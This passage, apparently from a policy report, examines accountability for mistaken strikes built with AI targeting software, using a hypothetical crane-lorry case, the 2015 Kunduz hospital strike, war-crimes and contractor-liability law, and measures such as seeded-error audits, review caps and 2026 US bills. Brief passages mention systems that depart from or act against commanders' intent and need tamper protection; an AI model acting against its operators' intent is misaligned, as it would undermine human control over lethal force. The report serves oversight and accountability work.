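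A careful staff with plenty of time can use almost any ranking tool lawfully, so a lawyer who reviews only the program may readily approve it. The lawyer would also need to consider the expected workload, the combined error rates of the software and its users, and what happens when the data are old or the weapon changes. A significant new setting or data source would call for another review. Even a review this broad couldn't establish that a future strike will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target at the time.

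Article 36 doesn't bind the United States as a treaty rule, and the Pentagon's legal reviews of weapons may not cover a tool that only advises a staff. The Pentagon could close that gap by ordering its lawyers to review targeting software whether or not it is classified as a weapon.

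## Who is answerable when a software-built kill chain errs?

When software helps build a mistaken attack, the state is answerable for any breach of the law of war, and a few people close to the strike may face discipline. Criminal convictions are unlikely because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and a mistaken strike can result from many small errors by people who showed neither. Victims have few ways to sue, although the US Supreme Court made some suits against military contractors easier in April 2026.

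### Eight people and one lorry

Suppose the brigade mistakes the crane lorry for a launcher and fires a missile at it, killing the driver and two road workers. Investigators find that eight people contributed to the strike.

| Contributor | What they did and knew | What they could have changed | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Marked photographs of crane lorries as launchers because the list of labels had no entry for cranes; didn't know what the photographs were for | Reported the doubtful photographs | The developer, who wrote the list |
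| Developer | Trained the model on those labels; knew it did worse on vehicles with raised arms | Put a warning on the screen as well as in the manual | The tester, who passed it |
| Tester | Measured 96 per cent accuracy on a desert range; knew the range had no building traffic | Asked for a second test in a town | The acquisition official, who set the deadline |
| Acquisition official | Accepted the software for use anywhere; had read the result but not the list of test vehicles | Limited its use to open country | The tester, and the brigade that used it in a town |
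| Officer who set the parameters | Cut the score needed for a nomination from 90 to 80 after two launchers escaped; expected more false alarms, but didn't know how many | Kept the higher threshold near roads | The commander, who wanted to miss fewer launchers |
| Intelligence analyst | Confirmed a nomination that scored 84 after looking at one image; knew that last week's image was available | Opened the older image | Headquarters, which sent one analyst 60 nominations an hour |
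| Approving commander | Took 20 seconds to approve a plan marked "confirmed launcher"; knew the analysts were overloaded | Refused, or asked for the images | The analyst |
| Weapons crew | Fired at a set of coordinates; knew nothing else about the target | Very little, unless the order was plainly unlawful | The commander |

The orchestration software had also chosen a missile instead of an aircraft because the developer's default settings favoured speed. A pilot might have looked at the lorry before attacking and noticed the crane.

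Asking who made the difference doesn't single out one person. If the officer had left the threshold at 90, the software would not have nominated a lorry that scored 84. If the labeller had reported the doubtful photographs, the score would probably have been lower. The analyst could have prevented the strike by opening one more image, and the commander by refusing. Each of them could also offer a defence that is mostly true.

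Having many checks can also make each person less careful. Suppose five people each have a one in two chance of catching a mistake. About 3 per cent of mistakes get past all five and reach the weapon (0.5⁵). If each person relaxes because four others are checking, and each person's chance of catching a mistake falls to one in five, about 33 per cent get through (0.8⁵). That is roughly ten times as many, even though all five people are still checking.

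### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this "the problem of many hands" and rejected the two usual solutions. One is to blame whoever is at the top, which would make the brigade commander responsible for a labelling mistake on another continent. The other is to blame the whole organisation, which treats the weapons crew and the acquisition official alike.

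Thompson preferred to judge people individually by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly. By this standard, ignorance excuses the weapons crew, who could not have known what was at the coordinates. It is a weaker excuse for the tester, who knew that the range was unlike a town, and for the analyst, who knew about the older image. A heavy workload partly excuses the analyst, but it counts against whoever decided how many analysts to employ.

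The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. The lorry case is mostly one of fragmentation. The tester can answer for a narrow test and the officer for a low threshold, though neither will feel responsible for three deaths. A force that looks only for the person who killed the road workers may conclude that nobody is to blame, even though several people have something to answer for.

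### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

American forces made an error of this kind without AI on 3 October 2015, when an AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew were supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners, who wanted to clear insurgents from a government compound about 400 metres away. The US military counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later counted 42.

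U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) blames leadership failures at many levels. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, had already set out much of the sequence: Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, called the strike an avoidable accident caused mainly by human error. Together the two accounts give this chain:

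1. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to American and NATO commands on 29 September, and Pentagon databases had listed it as a hospital for a year. But the gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so its crew left without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites.
2. Electronic equipment failed during the flight, and the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters.
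3. The crew believed that a missile had targeted them and moved about eight miles away, where their sensors were less accurate. The correct coordinates for the compound now appeared to fall in an empty field, so they looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital.
4. They asked the troops on the ground to confirm the target. The American ground commander couldn't see either building and relied on a description from the Afghans. The controller who relayed the commander's instructions then told the crew that nine people they could see in the compound were hostile.
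5. When the gunship moved closer, the coordinates pointed to the right compound. The navigator asked for more detail, but the description (an outer wall, several buildings, an arched gate) also roughly fitted the hospital, and the crew went back to it.
6. The ground commander then ordered an attack on grounds of self-defence, without the authority to do so. The crew had seen no hostile act.
7. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the list of protected sites but didn't notice the match.

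The gunship's crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes before they fired 211 rounds in just over half an hour. MSF staff began calling American officials about 11 minutes into the attack. The officers who took the calls needed almost 20 more minutes to work out that the gunship was firing at the hospital.

Hardly anyone in this chain did something that would have destroyed a hospital by itself. The early take-off was a reasonable response to an emergency, and the navigator asked sensible questions. The ground commander's order is harder to excuse. Burns (2016) reports in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* that investigators called the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist".

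The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) lists one suspension from command, seven letters of reprimand, six orders to attend counselling and two to retrain. Nobody faced a court-martial. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) acknowledges that some of those involved broke both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but explains that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

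KPBS (2016) reported that MSF called the punishments "out of proportion" to the damage. A reprimand can end an officer's career, so the penalties were heavier than they sound, but the military's own commanders imposed them administratively, and no court heard the evidence.

Campbell also rejected most of the investigators' general findings as unrelated to the "proximate cause", or direct cause, of the strike. That is a normal legal distinction, but it favours people less directly involved in the strike. In the lorry case, it would direct attention to the analyst and the commander and away from the test range.

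### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think learning machines create a deeper problem than having many contributors does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the maker and operator of such a machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either stop using these machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept harm that nobody is responsible for.

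In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmer may have warned everyone about the system's limits, the commander can't control what the system chooses, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires somebody to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

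One reply is that commanders are responsible because they chose to use the system. NSPM-11, the American presidential memorandum of 2026, also makes commanders accountable. A gunner can't predict where each shell will land but knows roughly how far shells scatter, and so can judge whether to fire near houses. Similarly, a commander who knows that the software misidentifies 4 vehicles in 100 can foresee that it will make mistakes, though not which ones. This reply is convincing when the commander has a trustworthy error rate for the place where the software is in use, but the commander in the lorry case had only a figure from a desert.

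Another reply is that the gap comes from institutions, which could close it by giving people clear duties. For example, they could have required an official to sign a statement that the test range resembled the places where the brigade would fight. Having to sign would have given that official a reason to ask whether it did, even if it would not have made the model better at recognising cranes.

This reply also has a limit, because an institution can assign a duty to someone who lacks the time or power to carry it out.

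Matthias's argument doesn't fit the lorry case well, because the model learned nothing new in the field. Wrong labels caused the mistake, and a test that included a few cranes would have exposed the problem. The argument is stronger for software that retrains itself on recent strikes, because no test run before the retraining can show how the software will behave afterward.

### The moral crumple zone

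A decision aid seems to avoid the gap because a person approves each attack, but that person may take blame that belongs elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which attention centred on the pilots' errors more than on automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

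The commander who had 20 seconds to approve the strike on the lorry is in a similar position. Officials often reassure people before a strike that a human makes the final decision, which also gives them someone to blame afterwards. An officer at Kunduz made much the same complaint about senior leaders. In a witness statement quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon strike on hospital in Afghanistan not a war crime* (2016), the officer asked them not to blame a man "ordered to sky-dive without being given a parachute".

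Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. The analyst had a relevant image one click away, and a force that never blamed analysts would give them less reason to look. It is more useful to compare how much blame people receive with how much they could have changed. Kunduz is a mixed case by that measure, because those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew.

### War crimes and the mental element

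A prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. Its article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. The court's judges have generally held that recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. A commander who honestly thinks the lorry is a launcher doesn't intend to attack a civilian.

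Additional Protocol I has a lower threshold, covering attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that this can mean recklessness as well as intent, depending on the violation. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in the *Galić* case. Central Command's explanation of Kunduz, which contrasts war crimes with unintentional errors, therefore leaves out recklessness, which falls between the two.

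The difference matters for a commander who knows the software is unreliable:

| What the commander had in mind | War crime under Protocol I's standard? | War crime under the Rome Statute? | Grounds for military discipline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the lorry was civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knew that a quarter of nominations near roads were wrong, and approved without checking | Possibly | Probably not | Yes |
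| Should have thought of the risk but didn't | No | No | Yes |
| Checked carefully and made a reasonable mistake | No | No | No |

The United States has ratified neither treaty, so an American prosecutor would have to work from domestic law.

Software makes recklessness harder to prove. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) considers indiscriminate attacks that people carry out with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support for targeting. One candidate for a lower standard is *dolus eventualis*, which in continental European law roughly means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo found that even this standard would often not be met, because working with such systems changes how people perceive the situation. An officer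 who trusts the software completely may never consciously accept a risk to the road workers. This has the awkward result that an officer who has doubts and goes ahead is easier to convict than one who never considers the risk.

Veto arrangements raise a different problem, because the officer's fault may be a failure to act. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a system programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Suppose an officer notices the crane with two minutes left on the countdown and doesn't press "stop". Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that a crime can seemingly be committed by omission only if it requires a particular result. Protocol I's crimes require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute's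 crimes of unlawful attack require only the conduct itself. The officer might therefore be guilty under Protocol I's definition but not the Rome Statute's.

In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who had defended autonomous weapons against critics who compare them with an idealised human soldier. Bo disputes the idea that mistakes in war must always go unaccounted for, whether or not AI caused them. States could, for example, make reckless attacks a crime under their own law. But a rule broad enough to convict the analyst could also punish thousands of tired people for ordinary errors.

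### Can a superior answer for the software?

Command responsibility makes military superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. The Rome Statute requires only that the commander should have known about the crimes, a much lower standard than intent. The doctrine looks like a promising way to hold liable a brigade commander who ignored signs that the software was confusing lorries with launchers.

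Command responsibility is hard to apply here because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and if the analyst and the crew made honest mistakes, they haven't either. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on liability for international crimes, warns that the gap in liability widens as the nearest person is further removed from the weapon. The doctrine would still apply if a commander knew that officers were recklessly approving strikes and the legal system treated such strikes as crimes.

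Military discipline avoids this difficulty because American military law can punish a service member who neglects a duty, and commanders can reprimand or remove people without a trial. Discipline could apply to the officer who changed the threshold, the analyst, the commander and the crew. It would not normally apply to the labeller or the developer, who work for a company, and the tester and acquisition official may be civilians too. Discipline is therefore the easiest route to use, but also the most likely to hold only the operators answerable.

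Its other weakness is that commanders judge their own forces. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. Those are fair grounds for leniency, but the same institution supplied the equipment and set the pace of operations.

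### State responsibility and war torts

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so nobody has to decide which of the eight people was most at fault. If the strike on the lorry broke the law of war, the state owes reparation. But a reasonable mistake may not break the law, and victims usually depend on their own government to press the claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

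After Kunduz, the United States made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, including $6,000 for each death, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. The military makes condolence payments to express sympathy, without admitting a legal debt, so it decides who receives them and how much they get.

Rebecca Crootof proposes a more regular system. Her 2016 article argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that in such cases states should pay but nobody should face criminal punishment. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons. International law gives civilians no individual remedy when a lawful attack accidentally harms them, and Crootof would have states compensate them for both lawful and unlawful harm.

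This suits software errors because the road workers' families wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking or how the model worked. It could also change what armed forces buy. Suppose misidentified vehicles cause 20 civilian deaths a year, and a tool that compares old and new images would halve that for $1 million a year. At $6,000 a death, the tool would save the state only $60,000 in payments. At $200,000 a death, it would save $2 million, more than its price. A government should want to save those ten lives anyway, but larger payments would strengthen an official's case for buying the tool.

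The best-known judicial argument against liability in war comes from *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the families' suit over the *Vincennes*. The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons for keeping ordinary compensation law out of combat. Fear of liability might make troops too cautious, war has so many innocent victims that compensating a few makes little sense, and few Americans would want to punish their own forces for acts of self-defence.

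These reasons are weaker against Crootof's proposal. The state would pay, not the sailor or the analyst, and all civilian victims could claim compensation. Caution is also less dangerous in a developer who has months to decide than in a captain who has minutes. The harder objection is political, because the states that carry out the most strikes would owe the most and would have to agree to the system first.

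### Can the victims sue?

The families in *Koohi* sued both the US government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis system. The government was immune because Congress has not allowed suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. The judges held that this immunity applied "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". They also dismissed the claims against the companies, reasoning that neither the military nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people the military directed force against.

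*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives contractors another defence. The case concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier told the government about the dangers the supplier knew of.

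The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits when contractors can claim such protection. In 2016 an employee of Fluor's subcontractor carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield that severely injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier. Hencely argued that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as the military required. The justices voted six to three to let the suit continue. A contractor that does what the government ordered may have a defence, but a contractor that acts outside its instructions isn't protected just because it was taking part in a war.

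The justices also repeated that *Boyle* generally doesn't protect a supplier of stock equipment, or one whose specifications didn't address the defect. They used *Boyle*'s example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the method of construction. Targeting software could be similar. If the contract required 95 per cent accuracy and left the labels to the company, the government didn't specify the labels that misidentified cranes as launchers.

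The families of the road workers would still have a difficult case. They would have to show that they were challenging the company's labelling and not the commander's decision to fire, which remains the military's. It is unsettled whether *Koohi*'s rule that suppliers owe no duty to such victims still applies after *Hencely*, which involved an injured American soldier. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore wider protection for contractors or restrict it further.

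Evidence would be another obstacle. The dissenting justices in *Hencely* worried that such suits would force the military to hand over sensitive documents and send officers to testify. In a case about targeting software, the government could ask the court to exclude secret material, and the families might be unable to prove their case without it.

### What software takes from an investigation, and what it can add

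The Kunduz investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of documents. They could ask the navigator why the crew went back to the hospital after the coordinates had indicated a different place. Nobody can question a model about the lorry in the same way. It may have stored only a score of 84, without reasons, and an explanation it generates afterwards may not describe how it reached that score.

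Investigators may also be unable to repeat the result. If they run the same image a month later and get 71 instead of 84, the company may have updated the model, somebody may have corrected a database, or the software may include a random element, as many language models do. Without the original software version and inputs, they can't tell which explanation is right or whether the 84 was sound.

The software's developer may refuse to disclose its training data and test results, and the military may classify the rest. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies mostly set their own safety tests for language models, and that those tests don't cover the law of war or military decision support. They want states to test the model together with its operators, interface and pace of work. Without such tests, the developer can defend itself by saying that the model passed,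 while the army can claim that nobody warned it about using the model in towns.

But software can keep a better record than people do. A log could show that the officer lowered the threshold on Tuesday, that the analyst had one image open for nine seconds, and that the commander's screen left out the score. The eight people would find it harder to blame one another if investigators could see what each had been shown. A log can't show what the analyst noticed in those nine seconds, and it is of little use to the families if only the army and the company can read it.

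Simple software might have prevented the attack at Kunduz. Headquarters had the target's coordinates and the list of protected sites for a minute before the gunship fired, and a computer can compare the two almost instantly. The military has since loaded the list into its aircraft systems. Such a check works only if the list is up to date, and the target data at Minab was outdated.

Somebody also has to study the records after a strike. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce harm to civilians, had roughly 40 staff in January 2025. It had nine by the end of that year, according to the Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey cite.

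## How can a commander's authority be tested and secured?

An armed force can test its officers' authority over the software by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch. To secure that authority, commanders must set the software's limits, see what it left out, and have enough time and standing to refuse. Much of this work can happen before a fight, but some checks delay attacks.

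### What an approval rate leaves out

If a brigade's officers approve 97 per cent of the plans they see, the 3 per cent they refuse may be exactly the bad plans or a random selection.

To tell these cases apart, the brigade has to know how many plans were bad and which of those the officers refused. It seldom finds this out in combat, but in an exercise it can supply the bad plans itself.

### A seeded-error audit

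A separate team prepares 600 plans and plants a flaw in 60 of them. One plan might label a crane lorry as a launcher, and another might pair a heavy bomb with the damage estimate for a light one. The officers review all 600 at their normal pace, on their normal screens, without knowing which are flawed. If they catch 18 of the 60, their detection rate is 30 per cent.

The sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 43 per cent. With 240 flawed plans and the same detection rate, it would narrow to about 25 to 36 per cent.

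The team also needs to count refusals among the other 540 plans. Officers who refuse 27 of them (5 per cent) evidently have some ability to tell good plans from bad, while officers who refuse 162 (30 per cent) are doing no better than chance. The team should examine the refused plans, because some may contain errors that nobody planted.

Two additions to the test can help find the cause of a low score. First, the team can give the same screens to experts with unlimited time. If the experts find 55 of the 60 flaws, the officers probably need more time or training, but if they find only 20, the screens don't show the evidence clearly enough. Second, officers can privately record any doubts about the plans. If they doubted 30 of the flawed plans but refused only 18, they may not feel free to refuse.

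Airports have used a similar method, threat image projection, for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that it inserts fictitious guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Missing a planted plan in a live targeting system, unlike missing a fictitious gun, could lead to real harm through an actual strike, so a brigade should run the audit only in exercises, with no weapons connected.

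### How an audit can flatter the reviewers

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. One plan in ten is flawed in the audit exercise, whereas in combat it might be one in 100. Officers may also concentrate harder because they know it is an exercise. The 30 per cent detection rate measured in the audit is therefore more likely to overstate their rate in combat than to understate it.

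Planting errors can improve detection, but mainly of similar errors. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers and feedback helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary trials, without a significant rise in false alarms. When students looked for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. A brigade that planted only crane lorries might therefore train its officers to spot crane lorries without finding out whether they would notice a clinic.

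The team should therefore plant several kinds of flaw and report the results for each separately, although this leaves a smaller sample for each flaw. If officers catch none of 15 plans with out-of-date target data, their true detection rate for that flaw could still be as high as about 20 per cent.

Planted flaws can also look artificial, a known problem in airport baggage screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes projected images with visible artefacts or implausible scenes. A brigade could check for this by asking people outside the exercise to guess from appearance alone which plans are fake.

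### Other measures of review

Four other measures can show how officers work, although each can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Difficult plans get no more time than easy ones | Officers studied the difficult targets earlier |
| Access to source data | Officers approve plans without opening the images | An analyst they trust has just checked them |
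| Changes to plans | Officers approve or reject, but never alter the weapon or timing | The plans already suit the commander's aims |
| Work without the software | The staff can't identify a target or build a plan by hand | None, if the staff had a reasonable amount of time |

A commander with real authority can approve a strike but change it, for example by choosing a smaller bomb. A log that records only approvals and refusals would miss such changes. Counts of changes and of opened images become less useful once officers know that a superior is tracking them, because an officer can open an image without looking at it.

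Testing officers without the software shows whether they still know enough to disagree with it. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require regular tests of manual target identification, threat assessment and engagement procedures. Its stated purpose is to let operators fight when autonomous systems are unavailable or unreliable.

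### Signed settings

Before an operation, the commander can set the scoring weights, deadlines, permitted weapons and limits on civilian harm, and sign them like any other order. Lawyers and staff officers can then object before anyone is in danger, and an engineer can't quietly change a weight afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), would require similar limits for AI-enabled weapon systems, covering actions, targets, area and time, which the systems could not widen without explicit human authorisation.

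The main objection is that a commander may not know what a weight of 0.05 means, which would make the signature only nominal approval. The staff can reduce this problem by running the proposed settings on 20 sample cases. In the launcher example, the commander would see the software choose a missile with 3 expected civilian casualties over a bomb with 0.5, and could ask for a different weight.

Settings also go out of date, since a weight chosen for open desert may be wrong in a town. An expiry date forces the commander to reconsider them. But a commander who changes the settings every hour until their preferred plan ranks first is no longer using them as limits, so changing the most important ones could require a superior's agreement.

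### Rejected options

Beside its recommendation, the software can show the feasible option with the lowest expected civilian harm and the best option that uses a different weapon. It can also show what would change the ranking. For the launcher, the screen might show that the bomb would rank first if one civilian casualty counted for more than 4.8 minutes of delay. The commander can dispute that trade-off much more easily than a score of 0.67.

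This partly replaces the colleague who would once have asked about the bomb. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have many kinds of expertise.

Extra options take time to read, and nobody could use a list of all 670 chains the software deleted in that example. Showing two on the screen is enough, and the rest can go in the log. The alternatives also don't help if the target is wrong, as with the crane lorry.

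### Output caps

A cap limits the plans that reach people each hour to the number they can review properly:

plans per hour = reviewers × (60 ÷ minutes per review) × 0.8

Capping the number of plans sent for review at 80 percent of the reviewers' capacity leaves a fifth of their time free, which keeps queues short. Nine reviewers who each need ten minutes per plan can review 54 plans an hour, so the cap is about 43. If three of them leave for other duties, the cap should fall to about 29.

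A cap lets some good targets escape, and an enemy can also exploit it. Decoys that generated 30 plans an hour would take up most of the 43 places, so the commander might reserve some places for launchers that seem about to fire.

Headquarters can also easily defeat a cap by shortening the review. If it cuts the review from ten minutes to two, the formula allows 216 plans an hour with the same nine people. The signed settings should therefore include a minimum review time.

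*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive click, but the officer needs about a minute to notice the crane. Delay alone may not achieve much. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets.

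### Consent near civilians

An attack should require a person's consent wherever civilians may be present, so that a backlog of reviews makes the attacker miss an opportunity instead of putting civilians at risk.

The rule depends on knowing where civilians are, which is often what the software gets wrong. A map made before a clinic opened would show the area as empty. The safer version assumes that civilians may be present unless recent observation shows otherwise. Most attacks on land would then need consent, while a ship defending itself against missiles over open sea usually would not.

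Consent is also impossible when jamming cuts the link to the person who must give it. The HALO Act would bar uncrewed platforms that lose contact from attacking targets an operator hadn't already selected. Armed forces could object that an enemy could then stop a drone swarm from choosing new targets just by jamming it. That is a real military disadvantage, though the swarm could still attack the targets its operators chose before they lost contact.

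### Fresh approval after a change

*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, 2026), a memo for the think tank IAPS, gives a good example of how to handle a change of weapon. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks the software for new options using only the weapons already in the area. The available munition has a larger blast radius. The software flags this and updates the damage estimate, and the commander and a legal adviser weigh the greater risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

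The HALO Act would require a commander's review before a system attacked a previously unauthorised target or materially expanded the target set or area. It doesn't list a change of munition as a trigger for review, so switching to a heavier bomb on the same launcher would need a new review only if the switch seemed likely to break the law or the rules of engagement, or to cause more harm than the commander intended. Because the software would have to detect that risk, a rule requiring review for any increase in expected harm would be easier to apply.

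Too many approval requests would delay attacks and get officers into the habit of approving requests without reading them carefully. Commanders can avoid some requests by approving substitutes in advance, if the target and time window stay the same and the expected harm doesn't rise. If 150 of 200 changes fell within those limits, officers would have to review only the other 50.

### Logs and a named person

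A useful log records the software version, the data it used, the signed settings, the options it removed and the reason for each removal. It also records what each officer saw, opened, changed and approved. The Kelly bill and the HALO Act would both require records detailed enough for later review, covering target data, decision logic and operators' actions. Software can keep these records without delaying an attack. The drawbacks are the storage the records need, the risk that an enemy steals them and the risk that nobody reads them.

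Naming one accountable person keeps the eight contributors to a mistaken strike from all blaming one another. It can also create a scapegoat, so that person needs the power to refuse, access to the evidence and enough time to decide. The HALO Act defines its "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That officer has the power to fix a bad process but may know nothing about a particular strike. It would be fairer to make one person accountable for the settings and another for each attack, and to judge each person by what they controlled.

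### How the IAPS recommendations compare with the Senate bill

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that Directive 3000.09 doesn't address decision aids, and that these systems shape a decision before a person enters it. They make four recommendations:

- Accountability: update the directive so that a named individual answers for each engagement, operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, systems keep logs and readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers review decision aids as a "means or method of warfare".
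- Research: pay for more testing now, protect the software from tampering, and test it in realistic simulations for behaviour that departs from its operators' intent.
- Purchasing: buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow their commanders' intent, and consider requiring suppliers to declare where nobody can interpret a system's reasoning.
- Training: teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail.

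The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own safeguards into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the language follows Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and substantial portions come from Kelly's bill. The table compares the memo with the Coons-Reed and Kelly bills.

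| | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Coons-Reed and Kelly bills |
|---|---|---|
| Software that only recommends | Covered | Unclear |
| Who answers for an attack | A named individual for each engagement | Commanders and operators in general |
| Review of targets | Every AI-generated target, at each stage | People can supervise and intervene where the design makes this appropriate |
| Records | Logs and reasoning | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
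| Legal review | Yes | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
| Tests of manual skill | Not specified | Regular |
| Failures and near misses | Not specified | A central repository |

The most important difference is in the first row. The Coons-Reed bill applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", which seems broad enough to cover an orchestration tool, but it also exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a contractor could rely on that exemption. The bill also sorts AI capabilities into two levels of human judgement, defined by risks to private data and to the mission, but it doesn't state how much judgement either level requires.

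The House committee's version comes closer to what Rosen and Anderson-Samways want. It would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets and weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

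The reviews the memo requires at each stage could take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per review, checking 1,000 targets at four stages would take about 667 person-hours. The later reviews would add little unless each used different evidence, such as an old image at the first stage and live video at the last.

The Senate's proposals are stronger on learning from mistakes. Kelly's repository would include cases in which a system chose a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it, and operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. His bill would also have the Pentagon's operational test office publish benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". A seeded-error audit could supply one such benchmark, as long as the office measured how many errors the people caught as well as the team's overall accuracy. The office faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, according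 to the Arms Control Association, so it might struggle to do this work.

### Judgement before the fight or during it

Many of these measures rely on judgement that people exercise before an attack. The case for this is strong because commanders can consult lawyers and test their rules on examples, and the limits they set still apply when communications fail. People under fire may also judge badly, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did despite having correct data.

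The argument for judgement at the moment of attack is that facts change. Nobody writing a rule at dawn can foresee that a particular crane lorry will drive into the permitted square at 11, or that a school bus will stop beside the launcher.

A simple calculation suggests using both an early review and a final check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are unlawful or mistaken when the staff lists them, and another 10 become so during the following week, perhaps because displaced families move in. An early review that catches 80 per cent of the existing errors leaves 4 of them plus the 10 new ones, or 14. A hurried final check that catches half of all 30 errors leaves 15. Using both leaves 7, if the final check catches half of the 14 errors that remain after the early review.

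How quickly an approval goes out of date depends on the place. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 1 per cent chance that civilians will enter an empty area. The chance that some have entered is about 6 per cent after an hour and about 30 per cent after six hours. A six-hour permission would be hard to defend there without a final check, but a ten-minute one might be reasonable.

Early and late judgement also suit different questions. An officer with 20 seconds has too little time to weigh civilian lives against the value of destroying a launcher, but may be able to spot a civilian bus nearby. Commanders should therefore settle most questions of value beforehand and use the last minutes to check the facts. Some questions of value must still be left until then, because a target's military value can change at the last minute.

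### Which checks slow an attack?

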